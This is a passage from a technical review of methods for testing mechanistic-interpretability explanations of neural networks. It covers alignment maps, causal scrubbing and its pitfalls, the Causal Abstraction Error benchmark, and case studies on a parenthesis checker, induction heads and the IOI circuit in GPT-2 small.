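Local consistency is therefore stricter about invented mechanisms and more lenient about omitted ones. It also penalizes small errors only slightly, even when they compound into a large error in the output. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, using 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local errors add up to very little. But after enough steps the two simulations end far apart, and a test of the final output would count the explanation as completely wrong. The local result seems more useful for understanding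 how the network works, and the output-based result for predicting its answers.

### A flexible enough map can fit any algorithm

The test of L₃ swapped a whole component. If S₁ is spread across many neurons, a researcher first has to find it. Distributed alignment search does this by training an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, that rewrites each activation in new coordinates, a few of which supposedly hold S₁. The researcher takes the values of those few from the source input and the rest from the base input, then converts the result back into an activation with φ's inverse. Training adjusts φ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's.

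Most researchers have used linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on φ, any algorithm that gives the right answers aligns perfectly with any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
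- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because an activation identifies its input, φ can behave like a lookup table. It can recover the input, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs, and put the result in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates retain the other information. A swap then creates a new combination of coordinates. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give the output that the algorithm predicts, so the inverse of φ can map the new combination to that activation.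 Because φ performs the algorithm's computation, the swap provides almost no evidence about how the network does it.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, so they also trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" had the same truth value. With linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially at the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer held the equalities in usable form there. The IIA was nearly perfect at every layer with complex maps. A complex map also reached an IIA above 80 percent on a network with random, untrained weights.

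The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover that untrained network. The experiments therefore show that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. One algorithm, which first copies the whole first vector, did not show the problem and stayed near 50 percent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps with too little capacity, since the vector seems to be present in the network's activations.

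They found the same pattern in language models when they tested them on completing sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, recording whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But complex maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step.

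A high IIA on an untrained model must come largely from the map, because the model has learned nothing about names. Sutter and colleagues found further evidence for this when they trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, which gave a low IIA. Ordinary held-out sentences had not exposed the problem because they reused names from training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore an easy safeguard, but the researcher has to think of a difference that the map can't handle.

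### Counting explanations in small networks

Even without complicated maps, one network can have many valid explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network and kept those that always gave the correct output. For each of these circuits, they listed every way to assign logic gates, such as AND or NOT, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations. They then started from an algorithm instead and searched for neurons that could implement it with an IIA of 100 percent. They tried only two algorithms and found 159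 matches, including some for each.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search had to leave out the larger circuits.

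These totals need careful reading because many of the explanations differ only slightly. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of a single circuit in another XOR network. Two of these interpretations differ only at the last gate, which takes its inputs from gates P and Q. The last gate computes NOT P in one interpretation and Q AND NOT P in the other.

| Network's inputs | P | Q | NOT P | Q AND NOT P |
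|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The interpretations differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could produce this case by taking P from the input (0, 1) and Q from (1, 1), and the network's answer would favor one interpretation over the other. The circuit search made no such swaps, so interventions could probably eliminate many of its explanations. The 159 matches are stronger evidence of ambiguity because they had already passed an interchange test. But that test changed only one variable at a time, so simultaneous swaps like those in the majority-vote example might eliminate some of these matches too.

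The number of explanations also depends on what the network has to do. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as they added gates, up to four. This may be because a network that computes more gates has fewer unused neurons that could be part of another explanation. But they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. If its earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

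Nobody can search a large language model this way, so we don't know how widespread the problem is there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct response to Sutter's theorem is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can rotate an activation but can't identify the input and compute an arbitrary function of it. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps approached perfect IIA only late in training, and their scores roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, as scores on a useful test should.

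A test restricted to linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly. If a network encodes a variable nonlinearly, a correct explanation can fail the test. Sutter and colleagues cite research that found language models arranging days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map can still isolate the plane that contains a circle, so such findings don't necessarily contradict the assumption. Csordás and colleagues (2024), whom they also cite, present a more serious challenge, having found recurrent networks that use fundamentally nonlinear representations for sequence tasks. A researcher also can't use a test that assumes linearity to find out whether the assumption holds.

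Requiring the maps to be linear doesn't remove every false pass. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task. The failure Makelov described, in which a swap activates a route the network wasn't using, can also occur along a single linear direction.

A compromise would allow somewhat more complex maps and penalize complexity, but it is hard to decide how much complexity to tolerate. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough classifier may learn a property itself instead of revealing that the network uses it. They proposed several ways to weigh accuracy against complexity but never agreed on one.

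### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Another response is to require the explanation to agree with the network at the intermediate steps. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose axioms for this in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, drawing on methods for analyzing computer programs. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps and translate between them in both directions. An abstraction function α turns an activation into the explanation's symbols, and a concretization function γ turns the symbols back into an activation.

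Let N_i(x) be the network's activation after step i, E_i(x) the explanation's result after the same step, and e_i the explanation's version of that step alone. R_i is the part of the network that runs after step i. Leaving aside the translation of the input itself, the four main axioms require the following equations to hold at every step, each with probability at least 1 − ε over inputs from a stated distribution:

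1. Prefix equivalence: α_i(N_i(x)) = E_i(x). The network and the explanation agree on the result so far.
2. Component equivalence: α_i(N_i(x)) = e_i(α_{i−1}(N_{i−1}(x))). They agree on a single step when both start from what the network had just computed.
3. Prefix replaceability: R_i(γ_i(E_i(x))) equals the network's original output. The explanation can take over every step up to this point.
4. Component replaceability: R_i(γ_i(e_i(α_{i−1}(N_{i−1}(x))))) equals the original output. The explanation can take over one step while the network does the rest.

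In the adding network, the first axiom would require the activation on (1, 3, 5) to translate to S₁ = 4 and w = 5. To test the third, a researcher would build an activation from those two values, insert it, and check that the network still outputs 9. The inserted activation is synthetic, meaning that it comes from the explanation and not from running the network on an input.

The axioms about single steps don't make the others redundant, because errors can build up. If each step disagrees on at most 5 percent of inputs, ten steps together could disagree on up to 50 percent, and twenty steps could disagree on every input. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test each axiom separately by counting the test inputs that violate it and calculating a confidence interval for the error rate. They applied the axioms to an existing explanation of a network that does modular addition, and to their own explanation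 of a small transformer that predicts whether a logical formula has a solution. According to their explanation, the transformer first parses the formula's clauses and then tries different values for its variables.

Palumbo and colleagues criticize both IIA and causal scrubbing for not directly comparing internal results. The axioms would catch an explanation with invented intermediate steps, unless α can extract the invented values from the activations. Sutter's argument applies here too. If α can be arbitrarily complex and no layer loses information, it can recover the input from any activation and calculate the values the explanation predicts. An equally unrestricted γ can return any activation that leads to the correct output. Every algorithm that performs the task would then satisfy all four axioms. Requiring agreement at intermediate steps therefore rules out invented steps only if the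 translations are also restricted.

Translating with α and γ also takes more effort than a plain swap, because someone has to write or train them for each explanation. Finding the translation can even be practically impossible, for example if the explanation is "this component stores the input" and the network stores a scrambled version of the input that is easy to compute but infeasible to unscramble. Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and don't claim that the axioms single out one explanation.

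### Accepting several explanations

Simplicity is an obvious way to choose among explanations that pass the test, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity can conflict with specificity, too. Redwood Research notes that one explanation may treat a calculation as a single node while another divides it into three. It says that researchers generally prefer the more specific version, despite its extra nodes, but it doesn't build that preference into causal scrubbing.

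A researcher could instead use different explanations for different inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) treats two inputs as linked if swapping each of the explanation's variables between them has the predicted effect, and looks for groups of inputs on which the explanation is fully faithful. This can show which inputs an explanation with a middling IIA applies to. But the resulting claim covers fewer inputs, so rival explanations have fewer chances to fail.

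Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Defenders of distributed alignment search replied similarly to Makelov, arguing that an explanation is useful if it lets people predict and control the network. On this view, having thousands of explanations of one XOR network is a problem only if the goal is to know which one is true.

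That is reasonable when the researcher has tested the kinds of input and intervention that will matter later. Outside that range, explanations that seemed equivalent can make different predictions. The explanations "NOT P" and "Q AND NOT P" agree on all four XOR inputs, but if someone edits the network so that P and Q are both 0, the first predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0.

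## Experiments on systems whose true mechanism is known

When two explanations of a trained network both pass a test, researchers usually have no independent way to tell which is true. Some have therefore tried the tests on systems they built or already understood. They write down the correct explanation, alter it to make false ones, and see whether the false ones score worse. In March 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three co-authors tested causal scrubbing this way in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, using small programs instead of networks.

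### Ranking 24 explanations of a sum

The first program added four random digits from left to right, computing ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃. Scheurer and colleagues wrote 24 explanations, one for each order in which the program might add the digits, and scrubbed each with 10,000 resamples. The true explanation had a mean squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels.

Swapping x₀ and x₁ in the explanation did not change the loss, which is correct because the first step gives the same sum either way. Other changes to the order raised the loss, and it rose further as the explanation got more steps wrong.

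Suppose the program's first step adds x₀ and x₁, but the explanation is that it adds x₀ and x₂. Under that explanation, the step gives 10 on both (4, 9, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 7, 5), so scrubbing may swap the step's results between these two inputs. The actual results are 13 and 5, so the swap lowers the final total on the first input from 20 to 12.

All 24 explanations predict the right total for every input, so comparing their predictions with the program's outputs could not have ranked them. Each explanation also specified the intermediate sums, which is why scrubbing could rank them.

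### Same outputs, different steps

Two functions are extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input under consideration, as quicksort and mergesort do. Quicksort picks one item and separates the smaller items from the larger ones, while mergesort sorts two halves of the list and merges them. An explanation with a single node, "sorts the list", fits both, and scrubbing can't show which algorithm the network uses.

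When one algorithm seems obvious, it is easy to overlook that a program could produce the same outputs another way. Scheurer and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether 1/x₀ is less than 1/x₁, with both numbers between 1 and 9. Their one-node explanation was that the program checks whether x₀ is greater than x₁. The scrubbed error was 0, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. The explanation is right about every output, but a reader would probably take it to mean that the program compares the numbers directly, when it actually compares their reciprocals.

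The equivalence also depends on the test inputs. A commenter pointed out that it holds only if both numbers have the same sign. For −1 and 2, the first comparison is true and the second is false. Scheurer and colleagues warn that an interpretation is "only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

Shlegeris replied that scrubbing can distinguish quicksort from mergesort if the explanation breaks the algorithm into several nodes. Suppose a network uses mergesort, but a researcher thinks it uses quicksort and that one activation holds the sorted items smaller than the first. Those items are 1 and 2 for both (3, 1, 4, 2) and (3, 4, 2, 1), so the explanation permits swapping the activation between the two lists. The activation actually holds the sorted first half, which is (1, 3) for the first list and (3, 4) for the second. After the swap, the network sorts the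 first list by merging (3, 4) with (2, 4) and returns (2, 3, 4, 4), which shows that the explanation is wrong.

But adding nodes doesn't always help. Palumbo and colleagues split the explanation of the comparison program into steps, with one node for x₀ where the program actually holds 1/x₀. Each number has only one reciprocal, so any swap that preserves x₀ also preserves 1/x₀, and scrubbing changes nothing. Interchange interventions can't distinguish the two explanations either.

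The axioms can reject the false explanation if the maps between activations and symbols must be linear. To pass, the explanation would need a map that turns 1/x into x for every x in the test. The linear map 3 − 2/x does this for 1 and 2, but for 4 it gives 2.5. A straight line meets the curve relating 1/x to x at no more than two points, so the explanation fails any test with three or more values of x. If any map is allowed, one of them can take the reciprocal, and the explanation passes.

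So extra nodes can expose an explanation that is wrong about which information a component holds, but not one that is wrong only about the form of that information. The form may not matter for predicting outputs, but it matters for editing activations, because doubling the activation that supposedly holds x₀ would halve x₀ instead.

### Errors that cancel

The explanations so far were at least right about the outputs. Scheurer and colleagues also found two explanations that were wrong about the outputs and still passed. Both passed because of cancellation, in which gains on some inputs offset losses on others.

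In the first case, the input is two bits and the correct label is their XOR. The program always returns the first bit, so it is bad at this task. The false explanation is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the program's output is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Input | Label | Program's output | Error before | Output after scrubbing | Average error after |
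|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | | 0.5 |

The measured error after scrubbing was 0.51, which differs from 0.50 only by sampling noise. Scheurer and colleagues count this as 100 percent of the loss recovered. Strictly, Redwood's formula gives zero divided by zero here, because the program does no better than shuffled labels, and that alone is reason to be suspicious of the result.

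The second program does much better than chance. It receives three digits followed by a number that is either −1 or 1, and it should return the sum of all four. It returns the sum plus 2, so its mean absolute error is 2. The false explanation is that the last number is irrelevant. Scrubbing replaces that number at random, with these results:

- In a quarter of cases 1 becomes −1. The output falls by 2, which corrects the program's mistake, and the error is 0.
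- In a quarter of cases −1 becomes 1. The output rises by 2 and the error is 4.
- In the remaining half nothing changes and the error is 2.

The average is still 2. Shuffled labels give 6, so the false explanation recovers exactly 100 percent of the loss.

Squared error does reveal this mistake, since scrubbing raises it from 4 to ¼ · 0 + ¼ · 16 + ½ · 4 = 6. But converting the result to loss recovered nearly hides the mistake again. With shuffled labels the squared error would be about 55.5, so the explanation would still recover about 96 percent of the loss.

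Some algebra shows when cancellation can happen. Let e be the program's original error on an input (its output minus the label) and d the change that scrubbing makes to the output. The mean squared error after scrubbing is

E[(e + d)²] = E[e²] + 2E[ed] + E[d²].

The last term is never negative, so the loss can stay the same only if the middle term offsets it, which means the changes have to correct some of the original errors. In the sum case, the program is always 2 too high, so the changes are uncorrelated with the errors. The middle term is 0 and the loss rises by E[d²], which is 2. In the XOR case, the middle term is −0.5 and the last term is 0.5, so the mistake doesn't change the squared error either. If a program makes no errors, e is always 0 and the middle term can't offset the last, so cancellation is more likely in models that do their task poorly.

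Measuring the error on each input separately exposes both false explanations. In the XOR case, every input's average error changes from 0 or 1 to 0.5. In the sum, the average error falls from 2 to 1 for inputs that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 for those that end in −1. Researchers at Redwood told Scheurer and colleagues that they had also started to examine the loss on individual samples.

An adversary that picks the most damaging permitted swaps would also catch these mistakes. In the XOR case, it could forbid swaps between 01 and 11, which only help the program, and the average error would rise to 0.75. One commenter welcomed this version of the test but expected the worst-case loss to be less smooth than the average and less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

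### Average loss or output divergence

Both cancellations arise because the test compares average losses rather than the outputs. Redwood Research considered comparing full output distributions but preferred average loss, so that explanations wouldn't have to account for noise. Even a network with random, untrained weights produces outputs, and explaining all of them would take a lot of work although the network does nothing interesting.

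Redwood's main example is a neuron that stores two variables at once. In a simple version, the correct answer is u² + v², but the neuron computes (u + v)², which adds an unwanted 2uv, called interference. If u and v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the interference causes a mean squared error of 4. If an explanation treats the interference as noise, scrubbing can take the 2uv from a different input. The errors then fall on the wrong inputs, but the loss is still 4, so the explanation passes. Comparing outputs would make the same explanation look poor, because the mean squared change in the output is 8, twice the neuron's original error.

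Redwood's argument works only if the interference is unstructured. If another part of the network compensates for it, scrubbing breaks the connection between the two and changes the loss, so the explanation has to describe the compensation.

In the comments on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a critic of average loss gave the example of an explanation in which only the sign of an activation matters. Doubling the activation should then leave the outputs unchanged. If the outputs do change, the network uses the activation's size and the explanation is false, even if the average loss stays the same. The critic also worried that average loss lets researchers dismiss whatever they failed to explain as random fluctuation.

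Defenders of average loss wanted explanations that help predict performance on new data, but the critic thought comparing outputs served this goal better. The network might use a rule of thumb that barely helps on the test inputs but could be crucial on others. Leftover memorization that now adds only harmless noise might also ruin performance later. An explanation of the average loss could omit both.

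The critic has the better argument about new data. In the algebra above, the omitted interference and the false XOR explanation look the same because the middle term exactly offsets the last in both cases, so we can't tell from average loss whether an explanation left out harmless noise or described the wrong mechanism. A researcher who calls the remainder noise needs separate evidence for that, including on the new data.

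Commenters proposed several other scores. One is the average absolute change in loss per input. It catches both false explanations, though it would miss a change that turned an answer 2 too high into one 2 too low. Another is to score the scrubbed network against the original network's outputs instead of the correct labels. The original network then has no error by definition, so scrubbing can't lower the error on some inputs and cancel out increases on others.

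| Score | XOR, false explanation | Sum plus 2, false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 before, 0.5 after | 2 before, 2 after |
| Mean squared error | 0.5 before, 0.5 after | 4 before, 6 after |
| Average absolute change in loss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average absolute change in output | 0.5 | 1 |

Researchers can calculate several of these scores from the same runs. If the average loss barely changes but the outputs change a lot, the explanation may account for the network's performance but not its individual answers.

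### Ten systems and more than thirty scores

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They collected ten systems with well-established explanations, including an adding circuit, a gas of 128 particles, a population of predators and prey, a gene network from fly embryos, the MOS 6502 processor, and a small transformer. For each system, they wrote the correct explanation, mapped its variables to the system by hand, and made invalid versions of the explanation. For example, one invalid explanation of the adding circuit has the internal carry backward but corrects for this later, so its final output is right.

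They then tried more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Some compare outputs on ordinary inputs. Others compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input, or check whether the explanation's variables can be read from the system's internal state. Causal scores test whether the explanation predicts what happens when something inside the system is changed. The causal scores were the most reliable at separating valid explanations from invalid ones.

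Méloux and colleagues also introduced a causal score of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version works as follows:

1. Choose one or more of the explanation's variables at random and give them random values.
2. Find a state of the system that corresponds to those values, and put the system in that state.
3. In some of the trials, also overwrite the parts that the explanation leaves out with random noise.
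4. Run the explanation and the system, translate the system's result into the explanation's terms, and measure how far apart the two are.

The CAE is the average disagreement over many trials. In symbols,

CAE = E[D(A(ν), τ(N(μ)))],

where ν is the change to the explanation, μ is the matching change to the system, A and N give their results, τ translates between them, and D measures disagreement. A second version starts by changing the system and works out the matching change to the explanation.

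The score also reflects how wrong an explanation is. The ideal gas law had a CAE of only 0.02 in a thin gas, but its error rose steadily as the gas became denser. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction, stayed accurate over a wider range of densities, but both equations failed at high density.

### Changing what the explanation leaves out

The hardest cases were six small systems with errors that ordinary inputs don't reveal. CAE was the only score to detect all six, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) detected two. Without step 3, CAE missed two, both involving parts that the explanation wrongly treated as irrelevant.

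One of these is the XOR leak. The explanation is that an input x sets m, and m sets the output y. Two other parts, a and b, supposedly do nothing. In the invalid case the system really computes

y = m OR (a XOR b).

As long as a and b are equal, the part in brackets is 0 and y equals m, as the explanation predicts, so changing x or m cannot reveal the leak. If a tester sets a and b at random, they differ half the time, and y is then 1 even when m is 0. If m is also 0 half the time, about a quarter of these trials expose the error.

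Causal scrubbing could miss this leak because, by default, it takes all of a node's irrelevant inputs from the same random example. If a and b are equal on every example, they stay equal after resampling. The noise in step 3 reveals the leak by creating a combination that may never occur in ordinary use. Whether the leak counts against the explanation depends on the explanation's purpose. It could describe ordinary behavior well and still be dangerous to rely on if someone might trigger the leak deliberately.

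Adding noise also has a drawback. In another of the six systems, it occasionally pushed the system into states that ordinary inputs never produce, which made the valid explanation look worse and harder to distinguish from the invalid one.

A third case shows how much CAE depends on the map. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The false explanation is that m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, which gives the same z for every x. IIA misses the error because it copies m from another run, and both versions still agree on z. CAE sets m directly, and with m = 6 the system returns 9 while the explanation predicts 7. Like the mistake with reciprocals, this one is about form, and here even a linear map could hide it by multiplying m by 1.5. CAE catches it only because Méloux and colleagues fixed the map in advance. They acknowledge that the score doesn't prevent someone from making a map complex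 enough to pass.

Thirty interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations almost every time. Rare errors took longer. In one experiment, a transformer ranked the tokens in a sequence, and the false explanation was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. Detecting the error with 95 percent reliability took about 2.5 interventions per token, or about 25 for a sequence of ten.

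### How close these systems are to trained networks

Scheurer and colleagues note that causal scrubbing works on any computational graph, so a failure on a small program could also occur in a neural network. They do not say how often this would happen. Successes are harder to generalize, because a test that works on a clean four-step program may not work on a network with redundant pathways and neurons that respond to several concepts.

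The ten systems in the later benchmark are more varied, but only the transformer is a neural network. A compiler called Tracr produced its weights from a short ranking program, without any training. In the main benchmark, the transformer handles three tokens at a time, and the explanation's only variables are the input tokens and the output ranks. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether CAE can check claims about a transformer's internal steps.

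The evidence for perturbing omitted parts (step 3) also comes mainly from two small systems, the XOR leak and one other, both of which Méloux and colleagues designed to contain the kind of error this step detects. They report that most of the ten systems have no parts that count as omitted, so step 3 does nothing there. In the transistor circuit, for instance, they classify the wires between the inputs and outputs as internal and don't perturb them. The case for step 3 is still convincing, because a test that never perturbs the omitted parts can't show that they are irrelevant. But it doesn't show how often explanations of trained networks fail in this way.

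Someone studying a trained network would also lack the benchmark's correct map between the explanation and the system, which researchers usually have to search for or train, and its valid explanation to compare against. Méloux and colleagues measured detection by checking whether invalid explanations scored differently from valid ones over 100 runs. A researcher with a single explanation of unknown quality has to decide instead what score is good enough.

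## Resampling tests on trained language models

Researchers ran the best-documented resampling tests on trained networks between 2022 and 2024, using two very small transformers and GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Low scores on these networks are hard to dismiss, even though the results and models are old, because networks this small should be easier to explain than large ones.

### Three claims about a parenthesis checker

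The first model Redwood studied was a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, which classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. The network was almost perfect on random strings, with a loss of 0.0003.

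Redwood Research tested three claims about it:

1. Only three heads pass important information directly to the output. Two "count heads" check that the totals match and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis. A "depth head" checks the running count.
2. The count heads use only what reaches them at the first parenthesis. This depends on whether that parenthesis is an opening one and on a first-layer head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses.
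3. The depth head reads every position, and all that matters at each one is whether the running count has gone wrong there.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered | Average loss | Recovered, measured from a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.30 | 47% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% | 0.52 | 10% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% | 0.69 | −20% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% | 1.22 | −113% |

The scores fall because more specific claims permit more swaps. With all three claims, a single run can combine activations from 51 different strings.

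The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the scores depend on their baseline. Only 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573. This network is very confident, and shuffling the labels gives it a loss of 4.30. The full explanation scores 72 percent against shuffled labels, but the scrubbed network's loss is more than twice that of the constant model. The team expected that rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs to make them less confident would bring its loss below the constant model's, which is plausible because the outputs still carry information about the string. Even so, a score of 72 percent doesn't mean that the explanation accounts for roughly three quarters of what the network does.

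An explanation can score well even when it is missing a piece. An earlier version of claim 1 left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88 percent, because strings that pass the simpler check usually pass the fuller one too. Adding the missing check raised the score to 93 percent and halved the loss on balanced strings, from 1.31 to 0.65.

In the other episode, the first version of claim 3 recovered 77 percent. The team then split the depth head's input at each position into parts and sampled them separately. This raised the score to 84 percent, although a more specific hypothesis should do worse. The network sometimes carries a faint sign of imbalance at positions that pass the check, and one such false alarm among 40 positions can change the answer. Mixing parts from different strings weakened these signs, which raised the score. The team judged the improvement unjustified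 because an adversary could require the parts to come from one string, returning the score to 77 percent. The 84 percent in the table comes from a separate correction, a more accurate formula for the proportion that the first-layer head computes.

### Revising the induction hypothesis

The second network had two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The team wanted to explain its induction heads, which predict B after the sequence A B … A.

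An attention head works with queries, keys and values. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it copies. The naive hypothesis, close to the standard account of induction, makes a claim about each:

- The query at the second A comes only from that token.
- The key at B comes only from a first-layer head that copies in the previous token, so it identifies B as the token that followed A.
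- The value at B comes only from the token B itself.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), Redwood's detailed account, tested these claims on web text, at tokens after which induction tends to help. The network's loss on these tokens rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received their activations from an unrelated text. Each score is the percentage of this 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers. A score of 0 percent therefore means that the induction heads contribute nothing useful, whereas for the parenthesis checker it corresponded to shuffled labels.

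| Hypothesis | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds every first-layer head's average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
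| Adds a rule for when the previous-token head attends elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The naive claims did much worse together than any did alone, which is why the test makes all the swaps in one run. Shlegeris later doubted that any simpler procedure could have given a single number for a whole explanation.

Each edit restored a route that the naive hypothesis had cut. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, and the induction heads seem to rely on how this changes the token's representation. The induction heads may also respond more strongly when two consecutive tokens match, as in X A B … X A, which would explain why a window of three tokens helped.

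The hypothesis with the highest score, 91 percent, exempted four heads from the test, and the team preferred a different one. Three of the four heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, and in the first layer a copy supplies the same information as the token. The next hypothesis therefore treats these three heads as attending only to the current token and scrubs the difference. It made a more specific claim and scored 86 percent. The last edit dealt with behaviors of the previous-token head, such as skipping over the apostrophe in "I've".

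The team used the scores to choose its edits, so the final figures probably make the hypothesis look somewhat better than it is. These figures also apply only to the selected tokens, and the same experiments recover less when run on all tokens.

### Two lower figures

Shlegeris described the results for the induction and parenthesis explanations as "numbers like 20% and 50%" in a comment on Redwood Research's post a few months after publication. The results posts give 35 percent for naive induction and 72 percent for the full parenthesis explanation. Shlegeris didn't say which experiments or baselines the lower figures came from.

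Different baselines and test distributions could produce a gap of this size. The induction score drops when the test covers all tokens, and the 93 percent for the first parenthesis claim becomes about 47 percent when the baseline is a constant answer. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda, Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, one participant estimated that strict induction explains perhaps 10 to 20 percent of what induction heads contribute, and another said this fitted the causal scrubbing results. Shlegeris may also have been thinking of the team's later tests on GPT-2 small, which gave 22 and 50 percent. The figures in the results posts are better to cite because readers can check how the team obtained them.

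### The indirect object circuit

The Mary-and-John task is known as indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) proposed that a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven groups, performs this task in GPT-2 small. In this account, some heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

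The measure of the circuit's performance was its logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the circuit kept 87 percent of the full model's average logit difference.

In an early version of this test, the researchers averaged activations over other IOI sentences. All of these sentences repeat a name, so the average preserved the information that a name was repeated, but not which one. Ablating the heads that detect repetition therefore seemed to do little harm. The researchers fixed this by averaging over sentences with three different names.

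Some heads in the circuit, called "negative name movers", lower the score of the correct name, which the name movers raise. This may help on other text, where copying a name would be a mistake, but it only hurts performance on IOI sentences. A researcher looking for the parts that produce good performance might therefore leave these heads out.

A circuit can match the full model even when it omits mechanisms, if their contributions cancel out. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 2, and some undiscovered heads add 2. The full model's logit difference is then 3. A circuit with only the name movers also gives 3, so it scores 100 percent. Adding the negative heads improves the circuit but lowers its score to 33 percent, which reveals that something is still missing. Resampling wouldn't reveal the omissions in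 the first circuit, because it would remove both omitted contributions at once. Wang and colleagues did include the negative heads in their circuit.

GPT-2 small also has backup heads that partly compensate when a researcher removes the name movers, which can make the name movers look dispensable.

Variengien, who had helped discover the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. The first version scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit but left the MLP blocks alone, since the original work had made no claims about them. This version preserved 50 percent of the logit difference. The second version also specified which direct connections between the heads matter, and preserved only 22 percent.

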